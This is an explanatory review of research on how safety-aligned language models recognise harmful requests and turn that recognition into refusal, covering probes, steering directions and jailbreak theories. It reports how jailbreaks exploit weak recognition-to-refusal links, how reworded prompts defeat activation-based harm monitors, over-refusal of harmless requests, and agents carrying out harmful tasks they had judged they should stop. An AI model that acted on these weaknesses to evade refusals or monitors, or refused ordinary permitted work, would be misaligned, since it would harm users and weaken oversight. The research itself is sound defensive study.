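# Harmfulness Recognition and Refusal in Safety-Aligned Language Models

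## The claim and the terms it needs

Safety alignment is the training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns language from raw text. A safety-aligned chat model will explain how to edit a photo but decline to explain how to build a bomb. A refusal is an answer that declines the request. This behaviour is separate from judging a request harmful, since a model can refuse without any internal sign that the request is harmful, or help despite having one.

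Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, argued that models learn to tell harmful input from ordinary input during pretraining, and that alignment then associates that distinction with refusal. On this account, a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a safety-aligned model comply with a harmful request, mostly disturbs the association and leaves the distinction intact. Their evidence came from open models in the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, have since restated the idea as a "recognition-to-writing pathway" and tested it on 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. If the account is right, a developer whose model keeps failing to refuse harmful requests needs to repair the association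 rather than teach the model what harm is.

### Training a chat model

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to predict the next token in a very large body of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The result, called a base model, continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

In supervised tuning, the next stage, developers collect requests with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Preference training then uses comparisons in which people or another model judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements and adjust the chat model until its answers score well. Direct Preference Optimization, which *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes as a simplification,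 adjusts the chat model directly on the pairs. Either way, preference training shifts the probabilities of the next tokens towards outputs that people want (*P-Aligner*, 2025).

The result is an instruct model. Much of the research on refusal compares a base model with the instruct model made from it, on the reasoning that any difference between them came from the later training. But developers usually mix refusal examples into training that also teaches format, tone and helpfulness, so a difference between the two models may not come from the refusal examples.

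### From a request to the first token

A chat program surrounds the user's words with template tokens before passing them to the model. These fixed tokens mark where the user's turn ends and where the answer should begin. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the 7-billion-parameter models that Zhou and colleagues studied have 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter ones have 80.

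Each layer has two modules. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In the notation of Weng and colleagues, lightly condensed:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. Attention adds $a_\ell$ to the stream, and the MLP then adds $m_\ell$. Because modules only add to the stream, researchers can find what a module contributed by subtracting the stream before it from the stream after it.

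After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and samples one token. It appends that token to the input and runs again to produce the next one. Instruct models tend to open refusals with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the probabilities for the first token are good evidence of whether the model will refuse.

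The link is the computation by which harmfulness recognition causes refusal. Zhou and colleagues placed it in the middle layers. When they converted an aligned model's middle-layer hidden states directly into tokens, they got words like "sorry" and "unsafe" for malicious requests and words like "glad" and "good" for normal ones. Later layers refined these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. The paper uses "emotions" as a label for these intermediate words, not as a claim about feelings.

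### Probes, directions and steering

Harmfulness recognition is an internal state that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, whatever the model then does. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the hidden state $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

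$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. They then test the probe on prompts it has not seen. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high AUC shows that a probe can read the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed by detecting an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their wording or length.

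Directions bring the evidence closer to cause and effect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed their harmfulness direction, $v$, at the last token of the user's request, and took a separate refusal direction from the last template token, one step before the answer begins. The position matters because the model attends only to the current token and earlier ones, so at the end of the request it has processed all of the user's words but none of the template tokens that follow.

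Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of such a direction in the hidden states and observing what changes. If adding the direction makes a model refuse requests for recipes, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Its role in ordinary operation is less certain, because a large enough multiple can put the model into states that no real prompt would produce.

### Three testable parts

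With these tools the account of Zhou and colleagues divides into three statements, which could turn out true or false separately.

1. Recognition exists before alignment. Probes should then separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models about as well as in instruct models. If the separation appeared only after safety training, this part would be wrong.
2. Alignment builds the link. Between base and instruct model, recognition should stay roughly level while the computation that produces refusal grows. Finding that base models already turn recognition into refusal, or that alignment mainly sharpens recognition, would count against it.
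3. Refusals fail where the link fails. When a safety-aligned model complies with a harmful request, its hidden states should still mark the request as harmful. A jailbreak that works by making the request look harmless to the model would be a counterexample.

The third is the most open to counterexamples, because it covers every way a refusal can go wrong. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal but leave recognition fairly strong, while others weaken both. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, which concerns refusals lost through further training, claims only that worse behaviour does not necessarily mean the model has lost its information about harm.

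### Recognised or not, refused or not

Outputs alone cannot settle the matter, as a harmless question shows. "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a running program, and only the word "kill" makes it look harmful. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives a near-identical question as an example of a query that invites over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. The paper includes a model's ordinary answer about system commands, and its table sets the question beside a harmful request.

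| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states mark the request as harmful | Harmful request: refusal that follows recognition. Python question: over-refusal caused by a false alarm | Harmful request: compliance because the link failed. Python question: useful answer despite a false alarm |
| Hidden states do not mark it as harmful | Harmful request: refusal for some other reason, such as a trigger word. Python question: over-refusal without a false alarm | Harmful request: compliance because recognition failed. Python question: ordinary useful answer |

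Harmful compliance can therefore happen by two routes, which need different fixes, and over-refusal can also happen by two. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) provides a test suite for what it calls exaggerated safety behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues used prompts from it to test which route three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters take. At the end of the request, the hidden states of refused harmless prompts were mostly closer to those of accepted harmless prompts than to those of refused harmful ones. The models were therefore mostly refusing requests that they internally grouped with harmless ones. Weng and colleagues, however, report higher recognition scores for over-refused prompts than for harmless prompts that got a normal answer. The two findings are compatible because a prompt can score somewhat higher than the average harmless prompt and still be grouped with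 the harmless ones.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses a similar two-by-two. Its four outcomes for a harmful request are genuine refusal, informed compliance, blind refusal (refusing with no sign of recognizing the hazard) and deflection (neither recognizing the hazard nor refusing). A judge assigns these labels from the text of the response, so a curt "I can't help with that" counts as blind refusal even if a probe would find clear recognition inside the model.

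Researchers can also ask a model for its judgement directly. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. It also showed the same model the pages of each task separately and asked whether to proceed or stop. With step-by-step reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. When acting on those pages, they still carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81–89% of those cases the model had answered "stop" when asked. This is strong evidence that a model's actions can contradict its judgement. It is weaker evidence about the link between the two inside a single pass through the layers, because the question may prompt a judgement that the model never forms while it works.

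### Two meanings of "shallow"

Writers often call safety alignment shallow, but they use the word for two different faults. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses it for alignment that changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response, just enough to start a refusal. Depth here means position in the response. Part of the evidence is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence between aligned and unaligned models' predictions is largest for the opening tokens.

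A weak link is a fault in the computation across layers that should turn recognition into refusal. The term "shallow alignment" is best kept for a different fault, the concentration of alignment in the early tokens of a response. Either fault can occur alone. A model has a strong link but shallow alignment if recognition reliably triggers refusal however the user phrases the request, but training affected only the opening words of its responses. If such a model somehow began to comply, little would stop it from continuing. Another model might be trained to break off a harmful answer at any point, yet still have a weak link because unfamiliar phrasing keeps recognition from producing refusal at all.

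### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that alignment adds little knowledge predates the work on hidden states. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the three-part claim, named it the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with ...". They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 curated examples, with no preference training. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and these were paired with answers that partly or fully declined.

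The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirteen examples seem far too few to teach a model the concept of harm from scratch, which favours the hypothesis. But the test was small, and the score does not isolate what the 13 examples contributed. It also does not show whether the model failed to recognise the implicit malice or recognised it and answered anyway.

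The evidence for the hypothesis as a general theory is mixed. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which is impressive for so little training but still a minority. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) later tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment and found that it makes up a large share but doesn't include reasoning or the integration of context.

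Li and Kim (2024) adapted the idea to safety. As worded in the later conference version, their *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* is that safety alignment teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, in effect a binary classification, and that a few essential components are enough to do this. They call the choice a "reasoning direction", which is not a direction in the vector sense used above. The hypothesis only partly overlaps with the claim of Zhou, Yu and colleagues, because a model that learned to recognise harm only during alignment would be consistent with the hypothesis but would refute their claim. Li told NC State that the work suggests models need to keep re-evaluating the choice while they write, which would address shallow alignment more than a weak link.

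Two explanations of jailbreaks, also from 2023, are based on training goals instead of hidden states. The first, competing objectives, is that a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals, as when its tendency to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training fails to generalise to a domain in which the model is capable. Attacks designed using these two explanations succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models, on every prompt in a set drawn from the developers' own safety evaluations.

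Competing objectives fits well with a failed link between recognition and refusal, since a model could recognise the harm but still comply because another objective outweighs refusal. Mismatched generalisation is harder to classify. A model that understands an unusual request well enough to answer it may also recognise that it is harmful, in which case safety training never connected recognition to refusal for requests of that kind. Alternatively, the model may not recognise the harm in such requests. The outputs look the same in both cases, and outside researchers could not inspect the hidden states of GPT-4 and Claude because the models were closed.

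## Whether models recognise harmful requests

With open models, unlike GPT-4 and Claude, researchers can check directly whether a model with no safety training already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Such models do seem to make this distinction, but the evidence is less clear than it looked in 2024, because much of the early probes' accuracy could have come from the wording of the test prompts.

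### The early-layer classifiers

To find where in the network the distinction between harmful and harmless requests appears, researchers train a separate probe for each layer, usually on the hidden state of the last token, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The probe should be weak, because a powerful one might learn to identify harmful requests from hidden states that encode only the words in the prompt, and its accuracy would then reflect its own ability more than the model's.

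Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from three public benchmarks (AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench) and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones. For each layer they trained two weak classifiers, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, and a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons. At the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any attention or MLP module runs, both classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. It approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on the aligned models made from them, which is the evidence for the paper's claim about pretraining.

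The paper's t-SNE results fit this less well. t-SNE is a method that plots hidden states in two dimensions while trying to keep similar ones close together. In most aligned models, the harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in the base models they did not separate well. A linear classifier can find a distinction that makes up a small part of the overall variation, whereas t-SNE tends to show only prominent ones. So the distinction may well exist in base models but be less prominent there.

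### What the embedding layer can rule out

The near-chance result at the embedding layer does very little to rule out overfitting. Zhou and colleagues treated it as a control, reasoning that classifiers able to succeed by overfitting should have succeeded there too. But the classifiers read only the last position, and before any attention has run, the vector there depends only on the last token. In the chat format, that is the same template token for every prompt, so the classifier receives identical vectors and cannot tell the prompts apart. The SVM that sorted prompts into jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and normal requests scored exactly 0.313 at the embedding layer in all ten chat-format models, as one would expect from identical inputs.

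The first attention module then brings information from earlier positions into the last one, so the hidden state there may contain a rough record of the prompt's words. In the same three-way test on Llama-2-7B-chat, the neural network's accuracy rose from 0.329 to 0.971 across that layer. A concept of harm might produce such a jump, but a record of the prompt's words would too. A fairer control is a classifier that is given all the words and none of the hidden states.

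A second check in the paper makes the problem worse, because the classifiers could also separate two sets of harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues first gave their harmless prompts arbitrary labels. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most models and below 68% in the rest, so the classifiers were not simply memorising their training data. The researchers then tested whether the classifiers could distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. The topics were very similar, and the researchers found the two sets hard to tell apart by reading, but the classifiers were right about 94–97% of the time, averaged over the layers. Length may have helped, since the GPT-4 prompts averaged about 10 tokens and the Claude prompts about 14, but the researchers could not confirm this.

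This matters for the main result because the harmful prompts in the main experiment came from benchmarks and the harmless ones came from two chat models. A classifier that can identify a prompt's author could have scored above 95% without any information about harm.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish ten kinds of harm, including violence, hate and privacy violations. They used only harmful prompts, about 10,600 for training and 982 for testing. The average AUC was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, and rose only to 0.937 at the layer that did best on their validation prompts, about four-fifths of the way through. It fell to 0.497 when the labels were shuffled, which rules out memorisation. The readout could still be relying on vocabulary, since requests about guns, for example,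 tend to mention guns.

That pattern supports the suspicion that early-layer classifiers depend heavily on words. But it is only indirect evidence about harmfulness recognition, because the readout never had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its task was closer to sorting requests by topic, which is usually easier to tell from a few words than harmfulness is.

### The objection that probes detect wording

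*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for harmful requests mostly detect phrasing and trigger words. The main tests covered seven instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the rewording tests covered three of these. Each probe was an SVM trained on the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

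| Prompts that the probe had to label | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the training datasets | Harmful or harmless | Over 98% |
| Harmful prompts from new datasets | Harmful | 0–43% |
| Harmless prompts from a new dataset | Harmless | 79–95% |
| Harmful prompts with the harmful content replaced and the form kept | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The same replaced prompts, paraphrased | Harmless | 83–100% |
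| Harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words | Harmless | 20–60% |

A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the collapse on new harmful prompts. After training on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged about 10% of the new harmless prompts but none of the harmful ones from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, so it had the two groups the wrong way round. The probe had probably learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless training set, Alpaca, consists mostly of commands, as does HarmBench.

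Classifiers based on word counts did almost as well as those based on hidden states when the test data resembled the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the label from how often words and short phrases appear in each group, without using a language model. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets.

In the replacement test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to ask for something innocent while keeping their grammar and length, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the innocent versions as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased these versions, and the probes labelled most of them correctly, which suggests that the sentence form had triggered the false alarms. This second result isn't strong evidence by itself, since a probe that labelled every unfamiliar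 phrasing harmless would also have scored well. Combined with the earlier failure, though, it is strong evidence that the probes depend on sentence form.

The objection also undermines the comparison between base and instruct models. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their test on three base models and found the same pattern. Probes were over 99% accurate on familiar data but 33–47% accurate on harmful prompts from a new dataset, compared with 34–43% for the matching instruct models. If both kinds of model represent phrasing equally well, probes will score equally on both, whether or not either represents harm. The similar scores that Zhou and colleagues reported are therefore consistent with models recognising harm before alignment, but are weak evidence for it.

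These experiments show what the probes learned, but the hidden states may contain more. When phrasing and harm coincide throughout the training data, a classifier can fit the data equally well using either. Wang and colleagues think that the models do understand harm. They asked three of the instruct models to classify prompts directly, without a probe, and the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. No classifier was fitted to the labels in this test, so the result doesn't depend on phrasing learned from a particular dataset. The models could still have relied on trigger words, however, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions with little alarming vocabulary.

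The objection defeats the original evidence, but whether models recognise harmful requests remains an open question. Answering it requires prompts written so that their wording does not reveal the label, and a text-only classifier to measure how much the wording still reveals.

### Prompts with matched wording

Several teams ran tests of this kind in 2026. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) wrote sentence templates and filled each with harmful and harmless actions of matching length. A classifier using only surface features had an AUC of 0.54 on these prompts, barely better than guessing. A linear probe on the hidden states of Falcon-Mamba-7B reached 0.99.

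Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a recurrent state, where a transformer would use attention. Within each layer, a quantity called the step size controls how much each token writes into that state. Bosco and Srinivasan could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.95 using the step size and 0.99 using the layer's output, but only 0.78–0.79 using two other components. The distinction is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to transformers.

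Their result on five base Mamba models, with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, is more relevant to the claim about pretraining. None of these models had gone through safety alignment, yet probes on the step size reached 0.89–0.99.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the signal generalises. Template prompts are simple, and a harmful action such as a named crime is easy to recognise regardless of the surrounding sentence. When the researchers used XSTest and held out its hardest category from training, the AUC fell to 0.78, which is still well above chance.

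In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on four base transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. He trained the probes on XSTest, in which alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. He tested each probe on a type of prompt and its counterpart, both missing from the training data, so that it could not succeed by memorising which words went with which label. The probes beat his best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on all four models.

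This is probably the best evidence that base models represent something about harm beyond the words in a prompt. It also qualifies the claim that recognition happens in the first few layers. Tsatsos used the training data to select the layer for each probe, and the selected layers were in the middle of the network or later. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, they were mostly layers 17 to 19, and in Llama they were between 12 and 23. Probes on early layers might have done nearly as well. But the result would make sense if the first layers mostly represent vocabulary and the model needs more layers to distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

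The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar data. Tsatsos assembled 2,474 prompts from other sources, including 1,319 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but were judged safe in its moderation process. The probes' lead shrank to 0.03 in the worst case and stayed at 0.20 in the best. They also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. The probes were therefore partly detecting the appearance of harm, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

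He then applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the instruct model made from the same base and to a reasoning model trained from it. Further training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. A classifier fitted before any safety training still worked afterwards, which is stronger evidence of continuity than similar scores from two separately fitted classifiers. Weng and colleagues' comparison of 18 base and instruct pairs is also relevant. The probe may still detect the appearance of harm as well as harm itself, since its errors could carry over too.

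### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A harmless prompt that contains alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, is fairly easy to recognise as harmless. Legitimate requests about dangerous subjects are harder to judge. A request to analyse malware for an authorised investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to deploy it on a stranger's computer.

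Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar sentence structure, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. He used five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had modified the refusal behaviour of two of them. He fitted a difference-of-means direction for each model on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and set a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then applied both unchanged to the pairs.

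The probes' AUC was 0.996–0.999 on ordinary data but only 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At the chosen thresholds, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also 69–99% of the legitimate ones. The probe for Llama flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

Within a pair, however, the harmful request usually scored higher than its legitimate partner, with a pair-ranking score of 0.83–0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Both findings make sense if the score adds the danger of the topic to the harmfulness of the request. Two requests about the same malware share a topic, so their scores would differ only by the harmfulness of the request. A single threshold for all subjects also has to work across topics, where legitimate work on a very dangerous topic can score higher than a harmful request on a milder one.

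The models do seem to contain the information needed to do better. When Schwarz trained readouts on the matched pairs themselves, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. The weak point was again the training data. Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts differ greatly in topic, so training on them does little to make a probe learn the finer distinction. All five models had been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether base models contain that distinction too.

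His results also cast some doubt on the idea that probes react to trigger words. The same probes raised few false alarms on the harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes raised them on 40–80% of those prompts. The two studies used different training data, layers, thresholds and ways of combining a prompt's tokens, so a false-alarm rate reflects the particular probe at least as much as the model.

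Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked whether hidden states offer more than a good text classifier. They tested 15 instruct models from four developers on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful requests appeared in slang, technical terms, persuasive arguments or jailbreak-style wrappers. Some harmless requests had similar wrappers, and others had a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. On familiar prompts, the activation monitors had an AUC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, a linear probe at the last token of the user's request had a median AUC of 0.809, even with 2,000 training examples per class.

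A word-count classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.75, so the probe used information beyond individual words. The probe did no better overall than a classifier built on sentence embeddings, which scored 0.794. A sentence embedding is a vector that a small separate model produces to represent a sentence's meaning.

That tie weakens the case for using a chat model's hidden states as a safety monitor, because a small outside model provides much the same signal. It is less damaging to the claim that models recognise harm. The embedding classifier also works from meaning, so the tie suggests that the chat models' hidden states make about as much of the meaning relevant to harm available as a small sentence model does. However, the tie counts against the hope that a large model's hidden states contain a far deeper judgement than the text would support.

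On persuasive framing, where the prompt gives a legitimate-sounding reason for a harmful request, the probe beat the comparable embedding classifier by 0.11 AUC, with a clear lead in all 15 models. It also did much better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones with an alarming word inserted. But with the threshold set for those prompts, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models themselves refused about 4% of them. Mishra and colleagues also note that the training data contained harmless prompts with similarly alarming words.

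The 2026 tests mostly agree once differences in task difficulty are taken into account. Models encode harm in a form that word counts do not capture, and base models already do so to some extent. This signal separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when topic and wording also give clues, and moderately well when they do not. The results therefore support a weaker version of the first part of Zhou and colleagues' account, in which pretraining supplies usable information about harm but not the near-perfect recognition that the early classifiers suggested.

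### Information the model may not use

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, since hidden states contain much that has no obvious bearing on the answer. The classifiers of Zhou and colleagues, for example, could distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude, a difference that presumably does not affect whether a model refuses.

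In an instruct model, there is also some doubt about what a successful probe detects. By the last template token, the model may already represent its coming refusal. Since aligned models refuse most plainly harmful requests, a probe trained at that token to detect harm may instead detect the coming refusal. Mishra and colleagues found that scores at that position closely followed each model's own refusals, while scores at the end of the user's request mostly did not. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers used the last position of the whole input, which in the chat format is the last template token. Results from base models are less open to this confusion because those models have had no safety training to make them refuse.

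Bosco and Srinivasan trained a detector that used a direction in the hidden states to identify harmful prompts. It identified them well, but amplifying that direction did not control refusal. A different direction, computed from the difference between the average harmful and harmless states, did control refusal. Both directions carried information about harm, so only an intervention such as steering could have revealed this difference in their effects.

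## How safety training turns recognition into refusal

Base models carry usable information about harm but do not reliably refuse harmful requests. Later training must either make that information affect the answer or teach the model to refuse without using it. Researchers first looked for the change by decoding a model's middle layers into words. More recent work measures what each module adds to the residual stream, then alters those additions to see whether refusals change.

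### Words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues got their middle-layer words with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into token scores, or logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The list is a rough guide to what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, the first few layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24 of 32, positive words appeared for harmless requests and negative or apologetic words for harmful ones. In the base model, Llama-2-7B, the middle layers gave the same sort of token for both kinds of request, such as "answer" or "quelle". The researchers concluded that alignment adds the step that links harm to negative words.

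To compare models, they measured how often the same tokens recur across different prompts. For each of $N$ prompts, they took the $K$ tokens that scored highest at layer $\ell$. They then counted $f_\ell(t)$, the number of prompts whose list included token $t$, and collected the $K$ tokens with the highest counts in a set $T_\ell$. The Top-K Intermediate Consistency of the layer is

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_\ell} \frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}$$

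As a hypothetical example, suppose $K$ is 5 and there are 100 prompts. If the five most common tokens appear in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 of the lists, the consistency is 0.70. It reaches 1 only if every list contains the same five tokens.

Zhou and colleagues calculated this for harmful prompts in seven chat models, with $K$ set to 5, and averaged it over eight middle layers. The table shows it next to the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

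| Model | Mean consistency | Attack success, plain harmful requests | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.81 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.66 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.36 | 5% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.25 | 11% | 65% |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.516 between consistency and attack success for plain harmful requests, and −0.810 for jailbreaks. Recalculating from the published figures gives slightly weaker values, about −0.46 and −0.80. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only seven models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for −0.516 runs from −0.91 to +0.39, so even the sign is uncertain. The interval for −0.810 runs from −0.97 to −0.15.

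The jailbreak correlation also comes almost entirely from the gap between the three Llama models and the other four. Among those four, higher consistency is not associated with fewer successful jailbreaks. The Llama models could differ from the rest in many ways, including how much safety training they received.

The measure also ignores what the recurring tokens mean, so a model that gave the same five formatting words for every prompt would score a perfect 1. The consistency score therefore shows only that the tokens are uniform, and the evidence that alignment links harm to negative words comes from reading the decoded tokens.

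### Scoring what each module adds

The logit lens gives a picture of the residual stream at one point but does not identify the module responsible for it. Weng and colleagues used a similar readout to assign the change to particular modules. They chose eight tokens typical of refusals, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", and eight typical of helpful answers, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". With $\mathcal{R}$ for the refusal tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ for the compliance tokens and $z_t(h)$ for the logit of token $t$ when the model's output conversion is applied to hidden state $h$, the Refusal Evidence Score is

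$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

This score is the log-odds that the next token comes from the refusal set rather than the compliance set. A score of 0 means the two sets are equally likely, and a positive score means the refusal set is more likely.

The Refusal Writing Score is the change in that score when a module adds its output to the stream. For the attention and MLP modules of layer $\ell$, which add $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$,

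$$\mathrm{RWS}^A_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell)$$

$$\mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell)$$

The following example follows one harmful prompt through one layer. All its numbers are invented, and each set has only two tokens.

| Point in the layer | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "cannot" | Logit of "Sure" | Logit of "Here" | RES |
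|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On entering | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| After attention | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After the MLP | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Attention raises the RES from −1.0 to −0.5, so its writing score is 0.5. The MLP raises it from −0.5 to 2.5, so its writing score is 3.0. Before the layer, the compliance tokens are about 2.7 times as likely as the refusal tokens, and after it, the refusal tokens are about 12 times as likely as the compliance tokens.

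A module that pushed every request towards "Sorry" would also get a high writing score, even though it didn't respond to harm. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted a module's average score on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. If the MLP in the example scored 0.5 on a harmless prompt, its harm-selective writing would be 2.5. All the writing scores reported below for base and instruct models use this difference.

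### Base and instruct models compared

The 18 pairs of base and instruct models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Weng and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts from JailbreakBench, each with a harmful and a harmless request that have closely matched sentence structures. This matching removes some of the wording clues that made earlier probes look better than they were.

Safety training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect from attention or MLP outputs, as measured by probe AUC averaged over the layers. The researchers trained the probes on the outputs of each module in each layer, using 70 of the prompt pairs, and tested them on the other 30. In all 36 models, attention outputs carried more information about harm than MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier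 to separate, while adding the MLP output made little difference or slightly reduced the separation.

Refusal writing changed much more. Summed over all layers, net MLP writing rose in all 18 pairs, while net attention writing rose in only 12. In every instruct model, the MLPs wrote more refusal evidence than attention did.

| Measure | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
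| Specificity of MLP writing to refusal words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Negative MLP writing as a fraction of positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |

A share of 23% is about what a quarter of the layers would contribute if all layers wrote equally. In instruct models, the last quarter contributes nearly two-thirds. The fall in negative writing means MLPs in different layers cancel one another less.

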